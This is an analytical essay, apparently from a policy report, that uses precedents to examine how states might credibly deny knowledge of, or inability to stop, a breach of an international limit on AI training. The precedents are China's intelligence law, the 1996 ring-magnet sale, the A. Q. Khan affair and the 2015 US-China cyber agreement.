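Debate over what these laws mean in practice has mostly concerned Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. American suspicion of the company predates the Intelligence Law. In 2012, congressional investigators concluded that Chinese law would oblige Huawei and its rival ZTE to let the state use their systems for malicious purposes, but they did not find that either company had done so.

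Article 7 gave Huawei's critics a much clearer text to cite. Within a month of the law's passage, Tanner (2017) warned in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that it created open-ended security obligations. He worried especially about foreigners' Chinese partners and colleagues, and saw a shift from defending China against spies towards helping it to spy. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, goes much further, describing Article 7 as an announcement that China would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets.

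Jeremy Daum, an American lawyer who founded the website China Law Translate, reads Article 7 more narrowly in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024). The text gives a narrow reading some support. Article 7 is one of the law's general principles and requires only help that is "in accordance with the law". Article 14 covers only "necessary" support. Article 11 directs the agencies to gather intelligence on foreign-linked activities that harm China, which sounds more like counter-intelligence than theft.

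But other articles support the broad reading. Article 10 lets the agencies work inside and outside China, and Article 2 includes economic development and the state's "other major interests" among the purposes of intelligence work. The law also gives a company no independent way to test whether the help an agency wants is necessary.

Huawei answered its critics by paying the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun for a 37-page legal opinion and filing it with the American telecommunications regulator, according to the Financial Times. The opinion argued that Chinese law does not authorise the government to make equipment manufacturers install "backdoors", hidden means of access to their products. Huawei also had the international law firm Clifford Chance review the opinion, and called the advice independent in its promotional material. But *Lawfare by proxy*, an article from the Czech research group Sinopsis,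 found that the Clifford Chance review contained a disclaimer that it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law. The article also pointed out that Zhong Lun's managing partner was a deputy Party secretary. The opinion could still be right, but it is hard to imagine his firm publicly concluding the opposite.

Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, found the opinion unconvincing in his paper *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (Clarke, 2019), although he noted that his colleague Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supported Huawei's position. Clarke argues that the exact wording of the statutes matters less than the lack of an independent court in which a Chinese company can resist the government. Huawei could therefore be unable to refuse a demand for a backdoor even if it is right that no statute authorises one.

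China's vice foreign minister Zhang Yesui acknowledged in 2019 that organisations and citizens must assist national intelligence work, but said that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" when they operate abroad, the Financial Times reported. A foreign ministry spokesperson also said that Chinese institutions do not require companies to install backdoors. These statements were meant to reassure foreign customers of Chinese equipment. They would offer little comfort about an AI developer training a model in Hangzhou, where local law includes the duty to assist intelligence work.

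Clarke's argument is the most important one for an AI limit. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* supports it indirectly, describing the 2017 law as the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic. China's agencies had operated for decades without such a statute, so they are unlikely to have depended on Article 7 for cooperation. Even so, the lack of an independent court shows only that a company would struggle to refuse an order, not that anyone gave one.

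### Could these laws compel a banned training run?

None of these statutes clearly lets an official order a company to train a forbidden model in peacetime. The Intelligence Law comes closest. If the MSS wanted a model to analyse intercepted messages or find software flaws, it could commission one under Article 12 and demand "necessary" help under Article 14. The law would be harder to use for a general-purpose model meant to give Chinese industry an advantage, though the broad aims in Article 2 leave some room for argument. The mobilisation law's strongest powers require a formal decision to mobilise, and the remaining laws mostly let officials obtain information.

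If China wrote an AI limit into its own law, a company could have legal grounds to refuse an order to exceed it, because the order would be illegal and companies only have to help intelligence agencies "in accordance with the law". But to use this argument, the company would probably have to complain under Article 27 to another part of the state about an order it was not supposed to discuss. Few managers would take that risk when the same state controls their permits and chip supply.

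Beijing would probably not need to invoke the law to get a willing company to cooperate. The law would be more useful afterwards, to keep everyone involved quiet.

### Could they keep the truth from inspectors?

Chinese law is much better suited to hiding a project than to ordering one. An agency could classify the work, and anyone who then told outsiders about it could be guilty of leaking state secrets or of espionage. Because the Intelligence Law requires people to keep secret what they learn about intelligence work, a manager might not be free to admit that an order existed. If inspectors asked whether officials had requested the training run, a manager might say no whether or not they had.

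This secrecy also harms companies that have nothing to hide. Huawei could not prove that it had never received a secret order, because no document would exist to show that. An honest AI developer would have the same problem, and it might also need official permission to release records that would help clear it.

China could allow inspections of data centres despite these laws. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and regularly receives international inspectors at its chemical plants under procedures it has accepted. If it authorised data centre visits in a similar way, companies could cooperate without breaking the law. But this would protect only the disclosures Beijing had approved. An engineer who went to inspectors on her own, with evidence that their official tour had missed a building, would still be in danger.

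### The double effect of strong state powers

The same powers that would help Beijing direct a breach in secret would make it harder to believe that it could not stop one, because its agencies can enter a data centre, take its records and prevent its engineers from leaving the country. Foreign governments would have to weigh four possible histories behind a denial. In an involuntary breach, the Chinese government could not stop the firm or did not look, while in a directed breach, it tolerated or ordered the firm's actions. If all four histories seemed equally likely at first, the probability of a directed breach would be one half. If China's legal powers then persuaded foreign governments that Beijing could have stopped the firm, two of the three remaining histories would be directed breaches, and the probability would rise to two thirds. A denial alone would justify a much smaller change.

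However, that history can't be ruled out completely. Companies can lie to inspectors, and local officials may protect an employer that pays a lot of tax. A government can also have every legal power it needs but lack people who understand training logs.

A state's claim that it did not know about a breach is easier to believe than a claim that it could not stop one, because a state may have the right to inspect a firm without doing so. In the Log4j case, a ministry with broad powers went two weeks without hearing about a flaw that a Chinese company had already reported abroad. But the more information a state routinely collects, the less convincing a claim of ignorance becomes. Datenna reports that the revised mobilisation law clarifies what organisations must do when officials survey the country's mobilisation potential. If such surveys covered large data centres, Beijing would struggle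 to deny knowing about 100,000 chips, though it could still deny knowing what they were being used to train.

These laws harm China even when it does not use them. The Cipher Brief article argues that Article 7 made foreign governments more suspicious of Chinese citizens and companies generally. If a Chinese developer deceived Beijing about a breach, that suspicion would make other governments less likely to believe Beijing's truthful denial. The United States can also compel companies to act, so its claims that it could not stop a company would deserve scrutiny too, although American companies can challenge many orders before independent judges.

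A government thinking of using a company as cover may therefore prefer to leave its AI rules weak, with no duty to report large training runs and no inspectors able to check them, so that it can later blame a gap in the law. That excuse would be more convincing from a state with few other powers over its companies. If China used it, a foreign government could reply that Chinese state security officers have broad rights to enter companies and demand their records, even if the AI regulator does not.

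## Ring magnets and A. Q. Khan: two denials that Washington accepted

In May 1996 the United States accepted China's word that its leaders had not known about a sale of nuclear equipment to Pakistan, even though the seller was state-owned. In 2004 it accepted Pakistan's word that A. Q. Khan, the best-known scientist in its nuclear programme, had sold nuclear technology abroad without permission. American officials had reasons to accept both claims whether or not they were true, and governments would probably have similar reasons if a state said it had not known what an AI company was doing.

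### The magnet sale

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a cylinder, fast enough to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Ring magnets form part of the bearing that holds the top of the cylinder. China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), sold Pakistan about 5,000 of them for a reported 70,000 dollars. The buyer was the A. Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta, which enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb programme and was not open to international inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 report for the US Congress, says the magnets reportedly went out in three shipments between December 1994 and mid-1995.

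When China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, it promised not to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. It was debatable whether the magnet sale broke that promise. The magnets were not on the "trigger list" of items that suppliers may export only under international inspection, and similar magnets are used in stereos and windscreen wipers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, American officials conceded that the magnets were not on the list but argued that the spirit of the treaty ruled out any such help.

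Bill Gertz broke the story in the Washington Times on 5 February 1996. In a Hoover Institution article that is very hostile to the Clinton administration, he writes that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, learned of the deal in December 1995. American diplomats approached CNNC the next month, and it replied that it had "no information".

China's answers then changed several times. A vice foreign minister visiting Washington that week did not deny the sale but called it "peaceful nuclear cooperation". Ten days after the story appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman said China had never transferred equipment for making nuclear weapons to anyone. In later negotiations, Chinese officials would neither confirm nor deny the sale, but said such a deal would have been too routine to interest senior leaders. These shifts look suspicious, but a foreign ministry that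 had only just heard about the magnets might also have given inconsistent answers.

### Sanctions that would have hurt American exporters

A 1994 law required the US Export-Import Bank to stop financing exports to a country if the Secretary of State determined that it had "willfully aided or abetted" another state's efforts to get nuclear weapons. The bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees their loans, so the penalty would have fallen partly on American companies. A Washington Post article reprinted in Pressler's Senate speech *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996) valued the threatened business at nearly $10 billion, about 140,000 times the price of the magnets. Boeing and Westinghouse told the White House that sanctions would hurt their sales in China.

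The president could waive the sanctions, but the White House (1996) said on 8 February that he could not do so until the administration had determined the facts. A waiver would therefore have required Washington to declare officially that China had broken the rules and then exempt it from the sanctions. Officials reportedly considered both this and punishing only CNNC. At the end of February, Secretary of State Warren Christopher asked the bank to suspend new financing for a month while he looked for more information.

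The administration was divided over how much Chinese officials had known. CIA director John Deutch reportedly told a White House meeting that Chinese officials "at some level" had probably approved the sale. Defence Secretary William Perry agreed. Officials from the Commerce and Treasury Departments and the trade representative's office replied that there was no solid proof. The Congressional Research Service noted that those departments had an interest in promoting trade with China. Both sides could have been right, because a mid-level official could have approved the sale without telling anyone senior.

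Other disputes made Washington more reluctant to punish Beijing. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carriers. Christopher also wanted Chinese support for talks on a Korean peace treaty. When he met Foreign Minister Qian Qichen in The Hague on 19 April, he was asking for help while threatening sanctions over the magnets.

### The decision of May 1996

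On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. Christopher had concluded that there was "not a sufficient basis" for them. The department's spokesman said that China had promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors, and that senior Chinese officials had said their government was "unaware of any transfers of ring magnets by a Chinese entity".

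A reporter asked the president's spokesman, Mike McCurry, how anyone could believe that the leaders of such a tightly controlled society had not known about the sale. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996), he first replied that the United States had "no information to contradict their assertion". He added that Chinese organisations had a fair amount of local autonomy, and that the central authorities might not normally regulate a sale worth $70,000. He also said that the relationship with China was "too important" to let it become hostile. That last point is a reason to avoid a quarrel, but it has no bearing on whether China's leaders had known.

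McCurry told reporters that China would publicly confirm both the pledge and its leaders' ignorance of the sale. The foreign ministry's statement the next day contained only the pledge and did not mention ring magnets. Most of the world therefore heard China's claim of ignorance from American spokesmen. Beijing could not have made that claim publicly without admitting that the sale had taken place, which it avoided doing.

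The Los Angeles Times compared the deal to a consent decree, a legal settlement in which a company promises to stop a practice without admitting to it. Nancy Pelosi, a House member from Clinton's own party, criticized the deal, saying that China had "proliferated nuclear weapons technology and got away with it". She also pointed out that the bank was again free to finance sales to CNNC.

### The evidence that China's leaders knew

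The company must have known what the magnets were for. Valerie Lincy directs the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of nuclear and missile technology. In *Hearing on "China's Nuclear Forces"* (Lincy, 2021), she testified that a sale by a CNNC subsidiary to that laboratory "left no doubt" that the subsidiary was knowingly contributing to Pakistan's nuclear effort. Her argument is convincing about the company, but the Chinese claim was about the government's leaders. Her argument counts against them only if a state-owned company's knowledge is also the state's, which is a legal question as much as a factual one.

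Some evidence suggests that China's leaders could have not known about the sale. Robert Einhorn, the State Department official responsible for the issue, told senators in April 1997 that China still had no effective national system of export controls. According to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Proliferation* (1997), he said that exports of arms and specialised nuclear equipment seemed to need central approval, but that goods with both civilian and military uses did not always go through senior officials. The magnets arguably belonged to the second group. But Einhorn attributed most of China's troubling exports to conscious decisions by its leaders.

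CNNC answered directly to the State Council, China's cabinet, under Premier Li Peng. In December 1991, Li had attended the ceremony where CNNC's general manager signed a $500 million contract to build a reactor in Pakistan. China is also believed to have given Pakistan a bomb design and weapons-grade uranium in the 1980s. China's leaders clearly knew that the company did nuclear business with Pakistan, even if they had never heard of this order.

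The most likely explanation may be that no senior official approved the magnet sale because it could go ahead without their approval. If managers understood that Beijing wanted to help Pakistan, they could have filled a small order without asking, and senior officials could have truthfully said that they had not known about it. An AI company could exceed a training cap in much the same way if its government had told it to do whatever it took to catch up with foreign rivals and then did not ask how it did so.

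### The furnace sale

*China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2006) recounts a Washington Times story of 9 October 1996, five months after the pledge, about a CIA report dated 14 September. The CIA report allegedly found that the same company, China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, had sold Pakistan a "special industrial furnace" and "high-tech diagnostic equipment" for facilities closed to inspectors. Such furnaces can be used to mould uranium or plutonium. Chinese technicians were reportedly in Pakistan that September, preparing to install the equipment.

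The CIA report reportedly concluded that "senior-level government approval probably was needed" and that Chinese officials planned to submit false papers about the equipment's destination. If so, the officials knew about the sale and were helping to conceal it, so they could not have claimed ignorance. But the conclusion became public through a leak to a newspaper, and the word "probably" suggests that the analysts were inferring approval from how such exports usually worked. The report also does not show that anyone senior had approved the magnet sale.

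WISE, an anti-nuclear group in Amsterdam, repeated the newspaper's claim that the State Department had protested to China on 30 August. In public, the department said only that it had not concluded that China had broken its May pledge. It did not say whether the sale came before or after 11 May. The date mattered because an earlier sale might have broken the treaty or American law without breaking the pledge.

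Reporters raised the magnets again when Under Secretary of State Lynn Davis visited Beijing that November. Asked to defend the finding about a company under the State Council, she said that "we came to a view" that senior leaders had not known about the sale, according to the State Department's *Transcript* (1996). In May, McCurry had said only that nothing contradicted the Chinese account. Davis cited no new evidence for her stronger statement, and since May a leaked CIA report had given more reason to doubt it.

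### Believing a denial and accepting it

A government can accept another government's denial, meaning that it officially acts as though the denial were true, without thinking that it is probably true. Defence lawyers do the same with clients they privately think are guilty. Because acceptance is a decision, it can depend on advantages and disadvantages that are unrelated to whether the denial is true.

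Suppose an accusing government puts the probability that the other side's leaders knew of a breach at *p*. It would gain *B* by punishing leaders who knew. Whether or not they knew, it would lose *C* in trade and goodwill by punishing them, as well as a pledge worth *V*. It should then punish only if *pB* > *C* + *V*, or *p* > (*C* + *V*)/*B*. If *B* is 10, *C* is 6 and *V* is 3, it has to be more than 90 per cent sure that the leaders knew, so an official who was 80 per cent sure would still accept their denial. Without the pledge, the threshold would fall to 60 per cent and the same official would choose punishment. If *C* + *V* were more than *B*, the government should not punish even if it were certain that the leaders knew.

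The numbers are invented, and real governments do not calculate this way, but the ring-magnet case had all of these elements. Sanctions would have been expensive for American exporters and would have damaged a relationship that Washington needed for Korea and Taiwan. China offered a pledge in return for avoiding them. The law also required proof that China had acted "willfully", as well as proof that the sale took place. A claim of ignorance was therefore valuable to both governments, because it let Christopher spare China without denying the intelligence about the sale or asking Congress to tolerate a waiver.

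A dispute over Chinese missiles shows more clearly how far an official finding can differ from what officials believe. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's centre on weapons proliferation, testified in 1998 that China delivered 34 complete M-11 missiles to Pakistan in November 1992. For years the administration declined to make a finding, reportedly because nobody had seen the missiles outside their crates. On 9 September 1999 the American intelligence agencies publicly confirmed that Pakistan had the missiles. Five days later the State Department said that it needed a "high standard of evidence" and had still not determined that the most severe sanctions were warranted. It made a finding in November 2000, although the evidence had not suddenly improved. At the same time it announced that it would waive the sanctions in return for a new Chinese promise about missiles, which Washington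 wanted.

An accuser that accepts a denial publicly endorses a version of events, whereas a rival that stays silent about a covert act does not. This makes it harder for the accuser to use the same evidence later. The State Department had said in May 1996 that China's leaders were unaware of the magnets, so it could hardly cite the magnets in October as proof that those leaders had approved the furnace.

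### A. Q. Khan's confession and pardon

Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a company that supplied a European uranium-enrichment consortium. He brought centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and built up the laboratory that later received the Chinese magnets. From the late 1980s he and a network of foreign suppliers sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the ship BBC China diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December and told the Americans and British where the equipment had come from.

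On 4 February 2004 Khan appeared on Pakistani television, took full responsibility and said no government official had authorised his sales. The next day President Pervez Musharraf, who was also head of the army, pardoned him. Musharraf ruled out an independent inquiry and said Pakistan would not hand over its documents. The government kept Khan under house arrest for five years, until a court in Islamabad eased the restrictions in 2009. The government did not let American officials or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, question him directly, though it agreed to pass on written questions.

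Pakistan's government could have had good reasons to refuse even if it was innocent. Khan knew the secrets of Pakistan's weapons, and many Pakistanis revered him as the father of the bomb, so a public trial might have brought down Musharraf. But a guilty government would also have refused, because Khan could have named generals. The pardon is slightly more suspicious, because it gave Khan a strong reason to stick to his story and spared the army a trial in which defence lawyers could have called officers as witnesses.

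### What Pakistan's government knew

The evidence about what officials knew differs by customer. The Libyan deal looks most like private enterprise. The network ran it largely from Dubai, had parts made in a Malaysian factory, and used Swiss, Turkish and South African suppliers. The deal was worth up to about $100 million, and the Pakistani state had no obvious need for it.

Of Khan's customers, North Korea is the hardest to explain without the Pakistani state's involvement. Pakistan bought missile technology from North Korea in the 1990s, and Khan's laboratory built the Ghauri missile, first tested in April 1998, from a North Korean design. Many American officials suspected that Pakistan had paid partly in centrifuge technology, which would have required military approval. Pakistan said it had paid in cash. In his 2006 memoir, Musharraf wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen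 centrifuges. It is hard to see how so much equipment could have left a laboratory guarded by the army, probably by air, without any officer noticing.

The Iranian case falls somewhere in between. General Mirza Aslam Beg, who headed Pakistan's army from 1988 to 1991, favoured closer military ties with Iran. A former Pentagon official recalled him warning in 1990 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran if American support ended. Beg denied authorising any transfer.

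Khan is a poor witness for either side. In 2008 he took back his confession and said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. He had confessed under pressure, but by 2008 he wanted his freedom and reputation back. In 2011 the Washington Post published a letter that Khan said a North Korean official had written to him in 1998. It described secret payments to two Pakistani generals, including 3 million dollars to the army chief. Both generals denied the payments and called the letter a fake. Even if the letter is genuine, it does not clearly prove that the state directed a breach. A general who takes a bribe to ignore a breach is acting against his government's policy, but he may also be the person who sets that policy.

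Musharraf's account suggests that the government chose not to investigate Khan. He had removed Khan from the laboratory in 2001, and he told the New York Times in February 2004 that he had suspected him for at least three years. He complained that Washington had been slow to give him convincing evidence, but he commanded the army that guarded the laboratory and could have investigated without American help. At best, the Pakistani state gave a powerful man money, secrecy and protection from auditors, and then avoided finding out what he did with them. Some senior officers probably knew more, at least about his dealings with North Korea.

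The affair also raised questions about China. Kan cites press reports that China gave Khan a bomb design in the early 1980s in exchange for centrifuge technology, and that he later sold the design to Libya. A senior Pakistani diplomat said Chinese officials told him during a visit to Beijing in 2002 that Khan was in China bribing people and that they wanted him out. If that story is accurate, Beijing knew something about Khan's activities at least a year before they became public.

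### Why Washington did not press Pakistan

In 2004 the United States needed Pakistan for the war in Afghanistan and the hunt for al-Qaeda. Musharraf had survived two assassination attempts in December 2003, and American officials worried about who might control Pakistan's nuclear weapons if he fell. He had also just done part of what Washington wanted by removing Khan from public life. A week after the confession, President Bush said in a speech that Musharraf had promised to share what he learned about the network and had assured the United States that Pakistan would never again be a source of proliferation. In March the administration said it would make Pakistan a "major non-NATO ally", a status that makes it easier to buy American arms.

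Washington had already taken Musharraf's word. In October 2002 Secretary of State Colin Powell said Musharraf had given him a "400 percent" assurance that there was then no nuclear trade with North Korea. In March 2003 the State Department imposed sanctions on Khan's laboratory over missile dealings with North Korea, but told Congress that the facts did not warrant sanctions over nuclear technology. Once again, a legal finding let the administration punish an organisation for a lesser offence without punishing its government.

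Because Washington accepted the denial, American investigators could not talk to Khan, who knew the most. A year after Khan's confession, Porter Goss, then director of the CIA, told senators that "getting to the end of that trail" was still extremely important. Investigators did not know, for example, whether Khan had also sold the bomb design to Iran or North Korea.

### What the pledges changed

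Pakistan's pledge brought some changes. In September 2004 it passed a law controlling exports of nuclear and biological weapons technology and missiles. In 2005 it sent centrifuge parts to the IAEA, whose inspectors compared them with traces of enriched uranium found in Iran. Pakistan's cooperation was only partial, but the match supported Iran's claim that much of the contamination had come with imported equipment. No nuclear sale from Pakistan on the scale of Khan's has become public since. But the pledge did not produce an independent account of who had known about Khan's sales.

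China's pledge of May 1996 led to further steps, partly because Beijing's excuse, that it had not known what its own company had sold, gave Washington a reason to ask for export controls. A reporter in Beijing asked Davis how China's leaders would learn of the next sale if they had missed the last one. She answered that China would need licensing procedures, regulations and legislation. Given its excuse, China was in a weak position to argue that it did not need them. It issued nuclear export regulations in September 1997 and then joined the Zangger Committee, a group of states that coordinates rules on nuclear exports. In June 1998 it issued rules on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. China also had an incentive to act, because its nuclear trade agreement with the United States, unused since 1985, could take effect only if the president certified China's record. Clinton did so in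 January 1998.

In September 1996, Congress tried to make future claims of ignorance less useful by adding language on "persons" to the law governing the Export-Import Bank, so that a finding could concern a company as well as a country. American sanctions also shifted toward companies. Kan counted 15 occasions by the start of 2006 on which the Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese "entities", and none on which it had sanctioned the Chinese government. Sanctions on companies are easier to impose, but they treat the company as the culprit before anyone has established what the government knew.

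China's compliance with its 1996 pledge was uneven. The CIA called China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, though Einhorn said in April 1997 that he had no basis to conclude China had broken it. In 2004 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency told senators that Chinese organisations were still involved with nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, "in some cases" without their government's knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a 2015 update of Kan's report, inferred that in other cases the government did know.

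Lincy told the commission that China's state-owned companies have since stopped supplying equipment for making bomb material to facilities closed to inspectors. But sensitive exports have continued, mostly from nominally private companies and individuals selling goods that also have civilian uses. She describes Beijing's response as passive at best, since it neither prevents these sales nor punishes the sellers. One Chinese trader, Karl Lee, made so many transfers to Iran that in 2014 a congressional committee asked the Pentagon's intelligence agency to report on China's support for him. By then Beijing could not plausibly claim to be unaware of Lee, since the United States had publicly indicted him that April and offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest.

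## The 2015 US-China cyber agreement and China's hacking contractors

In September 2015 the United States and China promised each other that their governments would not steal business secrets by hacking. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI limit between the two countries, because the restricted activity could be carried out by private individuals or officials, in buildings that the other side could not enter, and neither government accepted inspections. American prosecutors have since charged people linked to at least seven Chinese companies with hacking, often on behalf of Chinese security agencies.

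### The wording of the promise

China entered the 2015 agreement under pressure. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers with stealing trade secrets from American companies, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. By the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was reportedly preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, and Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September.

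According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would carry out or "knowingly support" the "cyber-enabled theft" of intellectual property, which covered trade secrets and other business information that companies keep private. The ban applied only to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

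The promise bound only governments, so a company that hacked a foreign competitor for its own profit did not break it. It covered theft by computer but not bribing an engineer to copy the same files. Governments could still steal weapon designs, diplomats' emails and lists of dissidents, because the promise covered only theft meant to help companies compete. The word "knowingly" also made a breach depend on what officials knew, which foreigners can rarely observe. An AI limit with the same wording would bar governments from conducting or knowingly supporting very large training runs, but a private laboratory could carry one out on its own without putting its government in breach.

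Both presidents discussed this gap. At their joint news conference, Obama relayed Xi's remark that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people on Chinese soil. Obama said he "completely" understood, since he could not guarantee the actions of every American either. According to The White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), he said he could guarantee that his government would not sponsor such thefts, and that if it learned private people were committing them, it would take the matter seriously and help enforce the law.

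Obama's second guarantee partly closed the gap, because a government that learned about private hackers and did nothing would break it. Under the weaker version in the written agreement, each side would answer requests for help, cooperate with investigations as far as its own laws allowed, and report on their progress. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, and a hotline would handle disputes. The agencies China assigned to these meetings included the MSS, which American prosecutors later accused of directing many of the thefts.

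### FireEye's count of break-ins

The best public measurement of what followed came from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups of hackers that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks and 80 into networks in 25 other countries. The report's monthly chart shows active break-ins falling from more than 60 in 2013 to a handful by the spring of 2016.

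The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. A further drop came shortly before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought someone might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. If so, somebody in Beijing had more control over the hackers than Xi had suggested.

FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw on its customers' networks and through its own products. Investigators often discover a break-in months after it starts, so the last few months in the chart probably look quieter than they were, but this delay cannot explain a two-year decline. FireEye had a commercial interest in making Chinese hacking look serious, which makes its report of a decline more believable.

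A larger problem is that FireEye counted break-ins of every kind, while the agreement banned only theft for commercial advantage. Laura Galante, FireEye's head of threat intelligence, said it was hard to know whether the intruders worked for the state and whether their motives were economic, according to Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016). After the agreement, 13 groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Until March 2016, one of them collected an American technology company's files on navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses. In April and May 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms in the semiconductor business, but FireEye did not see them take any data.

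Journalists drew different conclusions from the same FireEye study. A Reuters report in Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), cited security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016) read the study as showing that the agreement had only a small effect.

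### Why the hacking fell

The decline started in 2014, before the agreement, so compliance cannot explain why it began. The charges against the five PLA officers came just before the decline, and Beijing may have cut back for the same reason it signed in 2015, to avoid punishment. If so, the promise recorded a decision China had already made, at least in part.

Xi's reorganisation of the PLA could have had the same effect even if he had no wish to please Washington. He put military hackers under a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015. The Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*, an American analysis of China's intelligence services, says the reforms probably shifted military hackers from civilian to military targets. The new force was created too late to have started the decline, but Xi had been centralising control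 of the armed forces since 2012.

Xi's anti-corruption campaign fits the timing better. FireEye noted that it targeted officials and officers who used state resources for their own purposes. If PLA hackers had been stealing secrets for companies that paid them privately, stopping them would have reduced commercial theft. Some of the earlier hacking would then have been unauthorised, even though the hackers were soldiers. FireEye did not identify any officer who had taken such payments.

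The hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye found that some groups had replaced tools after security companies exposed them, but it saw no coordinated change. One group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States for two years without changing its tools. These findings are evidence against a general order to be stealthier, but FireEye's data would not include any group that had hidden successfully.

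Finally, the hacking may have moved from the PLA to the MSS and its contractors. A New York Times report in the Star Tribune describes how Xi gave the MSS a larger role in hacking, which had mainly been the PLA's job. Provincial MSS offices often start and control these operations, and some pass the work to private companies. The PLA's conspicuous hacking could therefore have declined while hacking that was harder to trace grew.

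These explanations are compatible, and FireEye treated the agreement as one event among several. American pressure and Xi's domestic campaigns probably started the decline, and the agreement may have helped prolong it. The figures cannot show whether commercial theft fell as much as break-ins in general.

### The companies that prosecutors named

The American charges give a partial view of who was still hacking. In most of these cases, prosecutors say the company worked with a regional office of the MSS, but the alleged role of the state varies widely.

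| Company | First US charges | Alleged link to the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|
| Boyusec, Guangzhou | 2017 | None in the indictment |
| Huaying Haitai, Tianjin | 2018 | Worked with the Tianjin state security bureau |
| Chengdu 404 | 2020 | A defendant boasted of protection from the MSS |
| Hainan Xiandun | 2021 | Hainan state security officers set it up and ran it |
| Wuhan XRZ | 2024 | Hubei state security department set it up |
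| i-Soon, Shanghai and Chengdu | 2025 | Sold to police and state security bureaus |
| Shanghai Powerock | 2025 | An employee took orders from the Shanghai state security bureau |

The Boyusec case shows how a private company could do what the agreement banned governments from doing. Prosecutors alleged that in January 2016, four months after the agreement, one of its owners stole at least 275 megabytes of commercial files from the American company Trimble about a new technology for locating mobile phones more accurately. The indictment did not accuse any official, although independent researchers had already linked Boyusec to the MSS. Prosecutors may have lacked evidence strong enough for court, or may have had it and not wanted to reveal it.

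US prosecutors were more direct in December 2018, when they charged two men from Huaying Haitai over thefts from more than 45 technology companies. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the alleged hacking violated the commitment China had made in 2015.

The Hainan case is the strongest, based on the allegations. The 2021 indictment charged three state security officers and a hacker, and alleged that some of the stolen information was meant to help Chinese state-owned companies win contracts abroad, such as for high-speed railways. If this is true, officials directed the theft for a commercial purpose, which the agreement prohibited. Jamestown classifies Hainan Xiandun and Wuhan XRZ as front companies and i-Soon as a freelance business that looked for customers.

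### The i-Soon leak

On 16 February 2024, an unknown person posted more than 570 of i-Soon's internal files, including contracts, price lists and employees' chats, on the software-sharing site GitHub. Bajak and Kang (2024) report in *Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* that two employees confirmed the leak and said Chinese police were investigating it. Researchers also matched internet addresses in the chats to earlier hacking campaigns. The files are probably genuine, although the company may have exaggerated in its sales material and the leaker may have left things out.

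Natto Thoughts, a research group, counted 120 agreements signed by i-Soon's Chengdu office. Of these, 66 were with police departments, 22 with state security offices and one with the PLA, according to Jamestown. The remaining 31 were with other government agencies, institutes, state-owned enterprises and universities.

Drew Thompson, a former US defence official, found no i-Soon client at the level of a national ministry. If he is right, a minister in Beijing might not have known about a hack that a city police bureau bought. But i-Soon named the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry, as a customer on its website, and Defense One (2024) describes a contract with one of the ministry's research institutes in Beijing. The contract was for collecting evidence remotely on a Chinese telephone network, so it does not show that the ministry had bought hacks of foreign targets.

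Some of the prices were low. The Times reports that a local government in south-west China paid less than $15,000 for access to the private website of Vietnam's traffic police, and Bajak and Kang cite a price of $55,000 for hacking Vietnam's economy ministry. A system for secretly copying emails cost about $125,000 a year. At these prices, a local official could probably buy an operation against a foreign government without asking Beijing for money.

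i-Soon's employees did not act like disciplined agents of the state. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) describes a chat in which an employee announced that the team had hacked a university on a client's list, and his boss replied that the client had not asked for that university. Executives from i-Soon and Chengdu 404 also discussed rigging bids so that their government clients would pay more. A company that cheats its government clients is probably not a simple front for them, but it can still be useful to them.

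### Hacking first and selling later

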